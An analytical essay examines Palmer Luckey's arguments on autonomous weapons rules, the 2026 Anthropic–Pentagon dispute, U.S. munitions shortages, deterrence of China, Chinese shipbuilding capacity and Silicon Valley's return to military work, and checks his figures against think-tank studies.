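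Current Affairs' *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire* accuses him of thinking that an uncontrolled arms race is the way to peace. Luckey would probably reject the word "uncontrolled," but he has much more faith in out-building China than in negotiating limits with it.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

When journalists tell Luckey not to open Pandora's box, he answers that it has been open for a long time. In the TED interview, he cited missiles that home in on enemy radars, the Aegis system, which lets American destroyers fire automatically, and the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. He dated the radar-seeking missiles to before the Vietnam War, which is slightly too early, since the first American one in service, the Shrike, arrived in 1965.

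He is right that autonomous weapons are not new, but most of these weapons attack missiles or radars, which are easier to identify than people and are seldom civilian. He also said that it is too late to stop autonomous weapons. Governments have at least partly stopped other kinds of weapons, though. They banned chemical weapons decades after armies had used them on a huge scale, and blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

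In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules that are milder than the slogans Luckey argues against. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict. It would allow others if people supervised them and there were limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. The rules could allow a missile that searches a patch of open ocean for destroyers, but not smart mines on a school bus route, because the Red Cross wants such weapons kept away from civilians. Luckey could accept much of this without giving up his argument.

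Luckey told the Pepperdine audience that America's adversaries are waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries out of using AI in weapons. The voting record doesn't fit that claim. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution. China's position supports his claim better, because it has backed a ban while defining the banned weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

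Governments have also been negotiating in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their working group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a binding rule.

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

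### The limits he accepts, and what he fears

Luckey opposes giving AI control of nuclear weapons, calling the idea "all risk and no upside." This fits his general reasoning, because he wants autonomy where there are too few people to operate the machines or where jamming cuts the machines off from their operators. A country with a few thousand closely guarded warheads can find enough people to control them.

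On The Axios Show in March 2026, Luckey said he would build nuclear weapons but not biological ones. Anduril gives up nothing by refusing to build biological weapons, since an international treaty and American law already ban them.

Luckey worries much less about AI turning on its makers than about bad people using it. In 2023, Walker asked him whether the bigger risk was misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) or China being first to build AGI (AI that can match people at most mental work). Luckey chose China, "or really any country." He said he was more afraid of bad people with bad AI than of really good AI, and that a hostile state could already use AI to make autonomous or biological weapons, for example. According to UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he told an audience much the same, though he granted that autonomy could do "really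 spooky things."

His ranking had not changed by the May 2026 Hoover Institution interview, although AI was far more capable by then. He said conscious machines were "a long way away" but gave no reason. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do harm without being conscious.

The comparison with China is also flawed, because AGI gives China an advantage only if it does what China wants. If nobody knows how to make it obey, whoever builds it first has a problem, including the United States. Walker came close to this point when he asked whether America would have to solve alignment to win the race, because the public wouldn't accept unaligned AI. Luckey said it was "a little bit too late," since ChatGPT had shown every government what was possible. He explained why China won't slow down, but he didn't answer Walker's question.

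### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who should set the limits on military use of AI. Anthropic was supplying Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

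Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in late February, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense and did not call them wrong in principle, but he said today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

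The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Angelo noted that the government usually reserves this label for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI made their own deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force.

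Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

Luckey sided with the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. He told Ingber on SpyCast that arguing about Anthropic's two conditions misses the point because someone still has to define words like "target" and "civilian." In a democracy, he said, military leaders answer to civilian leaders, whom voters can remove, and a court-martial can punish those who break the law. He argued that a company that can switch off its product when it dislikes an operation has more practical power than most presidents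 have had.

He added that the conditions would multiply. If Anthropic has two, OpenAI might have three and Google another, and the country would have to work through them all before it could act. Foreign governments could ignore an American threat because they had heard from "Dario and Sergey" (Amodei and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin) that the companies wouldn't allow it. Luckey calls the result "corporatocracy."

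The worry about an off switch is fair, because no army should go into battle with software that a supplier can disable remotely. But it also applies to Anduril, which updates its software nightly. Any company that maintains a weapon's software so closely has some power over the army using it. The Pentagon can address this in the contract, for example by requiring that the software run on its own computers and that suppliers give long notice before withdrawing.

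Luckey's technical views on autonomous weapons are also close to Amodei's, since he distinguishes the AI that flies a fighter jet from language models such as Claude. A supplier ought to say so if it thinks its product will fail at a job and might kill the wrong people, and Luckey's second premise gives him a reason to want that warning.

Ingber made the best objection in the interview when she said the Pentagon could simply stop using Anthropic, whereas the label puts the company on a par with Huawei. "I super disagree," Luckey said, and told companies with such principles, "don't work with the military." His advice is nearly the same as her point. If Anthropic may refuse to sell anything, it is hard to see why it may not offer to sell with two conditions, which the Pentagon can reject. Elected officials kept their power to decide, as the deals with OpenAI and xAI showed. Luckey's fear would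 be more realistic if every capable supplier insisted on the same conditions, but even then Congress could change the law.

Luckey told Ryan in February 2025 that companies should be free to refuse military work. His advice to Anthropic is consistent with that, but his support for the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with it. The label goes further than ending a contract because it also limits what other defense companies can use. If the government can do that to a company for refusing its terms, companies are much less free to refuse than Luckey told Ryan they should be. He could have defended the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere and still opposed the label, but he didn't separate the two when Ingber gave him the chance.

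## What does he say about China and Silicon Valley, and do the figures hold?

Luckey thinks China will attack Taiwan if its leaders expect American weapons to run out. In his view, the United States can prevent that war by building weapons faster than it would use them and by selling them to the countries China threatens.

In Pirate Wires' *Palmer Luckey & Mike Solana On The Future of War* (2024), Luckey described how China could win without a major sea battle. If it had enough hypersonic anti-ship missiles, American ships would have to stay out of range while China took Taiwan, then the Philippines, then Japan. He said the United States already makes excellent anti-ship missiles, but not enough of them.

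He doesn't think America's larger defense budget solves this. In the May 2026 Hoover Institution interview, he said China is building a military mainly to take Taiwan, while the United States prepares to fight on two or more fronts anywhere in the world. He also said China gets about ten times as much for each dollar. That can't be true of the whole budget. Robinson put Chinese spending at about $400 billion. At ten to one, that would buy what costs the United States $4 trillion, which is more than four times the Pentagon's budget and far more than China's forces could have cost to build. Luckey used to manufacture headsets in China, and ten to one may be about right for developing a piece of electronics.

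### Missiles gone in eight days

On the Shawn Ryan Show in February 2025, Luckey said the United States would run out of missiles in under eight days of war with China. The figure matches war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, but only for one kind of missile.

Cancian, Cancian and colleagues, in *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, reported that the American side fired all 440 of its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) in three to seven days. Its supply of extended-range JASSMs, which hit targets on land, lasted about 30 days. The players used few of their 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, because the ships carrying them were mostly out of range until the fourth week. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* therefore warned of running out of "some munitions" in less than a week. Firstpost's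 headline two months before Luckey's interview, *US will run out of missiles in war with China* (2024), already omitted the word "some."

Still, running out of LRASMs would be a serious problem. Bombers can use them to sink an invasion fleet from beyond the reach of Chinese air defenses, and according to Defense Daily, each one takes nearly two years to build. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026) put the operational stock at fewer than 250, against a requirement of more than 1,000. At the rate the players fired them, 250 would last two to four days.

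Despite the shortages, the Chinese invasion failed in most of the games that CSIS published in 2023, although the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers.

The war with Iran has since used up some of the missiles that lasted longer in the games. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* describes heavy use of Tomahawks and JASSMs, and estimates that the United States may have fired more than half its stock of some air-defense interceptors. Most of these weapons take about three years to replace. Luckey told Robinson that he would like something cheaper than the Tomahawk, which his competitors make, but that the Pentagon should keep buying it for at least the next few years because American ships' launchers and crews' training are built around it.

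### Would more missiles deter China?

Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) makes the best case against Luckey's theory. It argues that low American missile stocks alone would not lead Xi Jinping, China's leader, to risk a war between great powers. He would also have to consider whether recent purges had left his army unready, whether Taiwan might still accept unification peacefully, and whether the war could turn nuclear. It adds that the United States still had plenty of torpedoes and shorter-range bombs, and had just shown in Iran how well it could fight.

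CSIS agrees with Luckey and finds it "hard to believe" that empty stockpiles will deter anyone. Brookings also wants faster production, so the two views are closer than they sound. More missiles would make a long war look worse to Xi, but they might not matter much if he expected to win a short one or cared more about Taiwan than about the losses.

Luckey's remedy also has a timing problem, because the years before the new missiles arrive could be the most dangerous. If the missiles take three years, China can see that its chances will get worse, which gives it a reason to attack sooner, as Japan had in 1941. The United States should probably still build them, since otherwise it will stay short of missiles.

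### The gun store and D-Day

Luckey's case for the US becoming the "world's gun store" rests partly on what Americans will tolerate. He told Robinson that people his age have watched good causes turn into 20-year wars costing $5 trillion while the highways at home stayed broken. He also thinks the collapse of Afghanistan's government showed that it is futile to fight for people who won't fight for themselves. On SpyCast he said Americans would not accept another draft, though he thought they might get their act together if China invaded Hawaii.

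Luckey is probably right about the draft, but defending Taiwan would not resemble D-Day. In their 2023 CSIS report, Cancian and colleagues found that troops could not reinforce the island early in a war, so volunteers already in uniform would do the fighting, mostly from ships, submarines and aircraft. They estimated roughly 3,200 American deaths in three weeks, more than the 2,500 or so on D-Day but far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" he mentioned to Ingber.

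Public opinion can also change suddenly. Most Americans opposed entering the Second World War until Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, and China might well open a war over Taiwan by striking American bases in Japan and Guam. Presidents don't always wait for public support, either. Brookings points out that Trump attacked Iran despite divisions in his own party and worries about inflation.

Luckey's claim is also hard to reconcile with his theory of deterrence. If China attacks when it expects to win, persuading China that Americans won't fight makes an attack more likely.

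Luckey models his gun store on Iron Dome, the system Israel developed with American help to shoot down rockets. On Pirate Wires he said such tools could turn allies into "prickly porcupines that nobody wants to step on." He complained that the United States instead sells allies weapons far too expensive for the threats they face, so that some have fired Patriot missiles costing millions of dollars at drones costing hundreds.

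Taiwan is an island, though, so the United States would find it harder to act as its gun store during a war. Ukraine's allies can send it weapons by road and rail throughout the war. Cancian and colleagues assume that nothing reaches Taiwan once the shooting starts, and in their war games Taiwan used all its anti-ship missiles in a week. It therefore needs its weapons beforehand, but CSIS estimates that the United States has yet to deliver about $32 billion worth of arms. The backlog includes Anduril's Altius drones. These delays support Luckey's point that a store has to deliver on time, but without wartime resupply, Taiwan would depend on American forces once its own stocks ran out.

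Weapons are also a poor answer to a blockade. Cancian and colleagues calculated that one ship a day could keep Taiwan's people alive, but that keeping the economy going would be hard because coal, oil and gas make up two-thirds of imports. Those ships would need an escort, probably from the US Navy.

### Does autonomy favor defenders?

Luckey has argued that autonomous weapons help defenders, which would make arming allies more effective. Taiwan's geography supports his argument, because an invader has to cross about 100 miles of water in large, visible ships, while the defender can hide thousands of small drones ashore. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month to give other forces time to arrive.

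Luckey himself gave the main counterargument on Pirate Wires. When Solana asked whether technology favors defenders, he replied that with large numbers of autonomous machines, "who has the larger industrial capacity" matters far more than who is defending. That gives China a huge advantage over a much smaller country. His example of AI helping defenders was nanobots that clear engineered germs from the blood, which he admitted was science fiction.

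His more cautious answer is better. Ukraine and Russia have each used hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. China could send its own drones to find Taiwan's launch sites or attack American air bases. CSIS calls for very large numbers of drones but says they are "not sufficient," because most lack the speed, sensors and striking power of piloted aircraft. Autonomy probably makes an invasion harder in the first weeks, but after that, the advantage goes to whichever side can replace the machines it loses.

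### Does China have 350 times the shipbuilding capacity?

Luckey told Ryan that China can build 350 times as many ships as the United States, but his figure varies. It was "dozens to hundreds" of times on Pirate Wires and 300 times in Defence Connect's *Luckey forecasts next war will be won on transformed civilian manufacturing*.

The usual source for such claims is a slide from the US Office of Naval Intelligence. The War Zone's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (2023) reports that the slide puts China's capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and America's at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. A ratio of 350 would require American capacity to be about 66,000 tons, which is consistent with the slide but not supported by it. A Navy spokesperson cautioned in Fox News' *Chinese shipbuilding capacity over 200 times greater than US,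 Navy intelligence says* that the slide was not an in-depth analysis.

China's lead in shipbuilding is enormous. CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* found that the country's largest state-owned shipbuilder built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than all American yards have since the Second World War.

But these are mostly cargo ships, and the ratio is so large because the United States builds hardly any. If American yards could build one more 100,000-ton cargo ship a year, the ratio would fall from 232 to about 116, even though both navies would have the same number of warships as before.

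Applying the ratio to warships gives absurd results. The United States builds about two destroyers or similar ships a year, so 350 times as many would be 700 a year. Luckey said on the podcast covered by Defence Connect that China, which has three aircraft carriers, could build 300 in the time America takes to build one.

The ages of the two fleets give a better estimate. CSIS's *Unpacking China’s Naval Buildup* says that about 70 percent of China's warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25 percent of America's. The Trumpet's *China’s Shipbuilding Capacity 232 Times Greater Than America’s* lists the Navy slide's projected fleets for 2025 as 396 Chinese ships and 287 American ones. Together, these figures imply that over some 15 years China launched about 280 of its current ships, or roughly one and a half a month, and the United States launched about 70, or roughly one every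 two or three months.

| Measure | China compared with the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Luckey on the Shawn Ryan Show | 350 times |
| Navy slide, total shipbuilding capacity | at least 232 times |
| Warships launched since 2010, estimated from fleet age | about 4 times |

Even four to one overstates the gap somewhat, because American warships are larger on average. A yard that builds cargo ships quickly can't produce radars, missile launchers or trained crews at the same speed. Over a long war, though, China could convert some commercial yards and use others for repairs. In the games described by Cancian and colleagues, the United States lost 15 large surface warships, and even at its fastest it could build only three a year. Luckey's number is wrong for warships, but he is right that China could replace its losses much sooner than the United States could.

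### Are all Chinese commercial ships built to military standards?

Luckey also told Ryan that China builds all its commercial ships to military standards. The claim refers to technical standards that China approved in 2015 to make new civilian ships useful to the armed forces in an emergency. They cover container ships, roll-on/roll-off ships (which vehicles can drive onto), bulk carriers, multipurpose ships and ships for loose general cargo. These types make up a large part of a merchant fleet, but they don't include oil tankers, for example. A ferry that can carry tanks also isn't necessarily as hard to sink as a warship. Luckey was more accurate on the other podcast, where he said the requirement applies to "many" commercial vessels.

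The roll-on/roll-off ships matter most for an invasion of Taiwan, because China has too few military landing ships for a full invasion and has practiced loading armored vehicles onto civilian ferries. Foreign customers help pay for this civil-military fusion. CSIS found that they buy 75 percent of the ships from yards that serve both civilian and military customers, and that many of the buyers are from U.S.-allied countries. China would find it harder to requisition the ships sold abroad, but it keeps the yards, the money and much of the know-how.

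### Who is ahead in technology?

In February 2025 Luckey estimated that Anduril was a few years ahead of China. Nobody outside the two countries' secret programs can check that. At a parade in September 2025, China showed very large uncrewed submarines and uncrewed jets like Anduril's Fury, so it is at least building the same kinds of machines. A parade reveals almost nothing about software, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. If Anduril is ahead, its lead is probably in software and experience, though its own record in Ukraine is mixed.

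By May 2026 he was emphasizing how good Chinese engineers are. He told Robinson that China has the world's best battery engineers and many of the best specialists in metals and optics. He said American universities teach people to choose components and draw a layout, while engineers in China work out how to manufacture the product and get it through five rounds of revisions.

He has also changed his view of Chinese factories, or at least his emphasis. On Pirate Wires, he hoped automated manufacturing would become an American advantage because China was "still very manpower intensive." In 2026, he called cheap Chinese labor an "outdated concept" and said the Chinese automate most labor-intensive production. The later view fits the evidence better, since China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

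Luckey still thinks America is far ahead at "zero to one," meaning inventing something truly new. He credits investors like Peter Thiel, who gave him a million dollars when he was 19 and living in a camper trailer. He also thinks Chinese schools sort children into tracks too early, which makes it hard to change fields and combine ideas across them. He makes one exception, a co-founder of the drone maker DJI, whom he calls "the Palmer Luckey of China."

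DJI is an awkward exception because it dominates the market for small drones, which is close to Anduril's business. Luckey attributes its success to government favors. He also agreed with Robinson that innovation happens where people make things. If so, America's lead in invention should shrink as long as China does most of the manufacturing, so his praise for Chinese engineers is a reason to doubt the lead will last.

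He would keep many more patents secret to slow the copying. He calls published patents "Chinese instruction manuals," because anyone in China can download them while American competitors must wait about 20 years to use the idea. Under his plan, Americans could read sensitive patents at a controlled site, and he would be satisfied if this delayed China by a year. Secrecy would also hinder American inventors, who learn from patents and need to know which ideas are already taken. A year's delay might justify that for a missile seeker, but hardly for most of what Google and Apple patent.

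### The "national divorce"

Luckey complains that Silicon Valley companies courted China while refusing to work with the Pentagon. He told Robinson that they championed everyone's right to an identity except Taiwanese people's. He remembers pirate, pride and world peace flags on Facebook's campus but no American flag.

Google is Luckey's best example, and its conduct looks as bad as he says. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Two months later, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would hide results the government disliked.

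However, Google employees fought both projects, which management had wanted. More than a thousand signed a letter about Dragonfly, which Google abandoned before launch. People who objected both to helping the Pentagon find targets and to helping China censor the internet were not trying to please China.

The Maven letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war." Its signers worried that the software could eventually help kill people and that Google would lose its users' trust by doing the work. They had a fair point about trust, since Google holds private information about people all over the world. Luckey's best reply is that someone will build these systems anyway, and that good engineers who refuse leave the work to worse ones. That is a reason for some engineers to take the job, but it doesn't show that those who refuse are disloyal.

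Luckey suspects disloyalty, or something close to it. He told Robinson that half of Facebook's staff were born abroad, and that a company where most people grew up in other countries will inevitably care more about those countries. He offered no evidence that the immigrants were the ones objecting. On Pirate Wires, a speaker gave a different explanation, calling the ideological motive "hugely overblown" and saying that companies avoided the Pentagon mostly to protect their business in China. The transcript attributes this to Solana, but the speaker may have been Luckey.

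That fits Apple, which depends on Chinese factories, better than it fits Google or Facebook. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010. If being shut out were enough to send companies back to the Pentagon, both should have returned years before Maven. Luckey could say they kept hoping to get back into China, and Dragonfly shows Google did.

He also says that YouTube, which Google owns, banned Anduril. This is weaker evidence than Maven. YouTube restricts much content about weapons, so banning a weapons maker may not reflect Google's view of the armed forces.

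### Had it never happened before?

Luckey told Robinson that the country had "never run that experiment" of separating its most innovative people from national security. As an example of how close the two had once been, Robinson cited David Packard, who co-founded Hewlett-Packard and then helped run the Pentagon under President Nixon.

But universities, scientists and companies had pulled away from military work before. During the Vietnam War, protests led Stanford and MIT to give up laboratories that did military research. In the 1980s thousands of scientists pledged to refuse money for Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. In the 1990s IBM, Ford, General Electric and Texas Instruments sold defense businesses, mainly because military spending was falling after the Cold War.

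The split of the 2010s was also only partial. In 2018, the year Google left Maven, Microsoft won an Army contract for augmented reality headsets, and Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The new development was that employees could make one of the world's leading AI companies give up a military contract.

### The companies return

Luckey wants technology companies to work with the military again. He told Robinson that people "rise to what is expected of them," and he thinks a talented programmer may leave advertising for something more important if the Pentagon shows him what the threat is. Luckey has followed his own advice. In May 2025 Anduril announced that it would build military headsets with Meta, which had dismissed him eight years earlier, when it was called Facebook.

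By then most of the large companies had returned. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. Meta opened its AI models to American defense agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. China had shut out Google and Facebook long before, so that can't be the main reason the companies returned when they did. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon's growing demand for AI and Trump's return to office are more likely causes.

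In late 2026 the large technology firms are mostly competing for military work, and disputes such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon are about the terms. Some employees still object. In spring 2026 more than 600 Google workers signed an open letter about the company's negotiations with the Pentagon. Robinson told his audience that Google's employees had forced the company's hand "again," but the news report he read out described only the letter, not a canceled contract.
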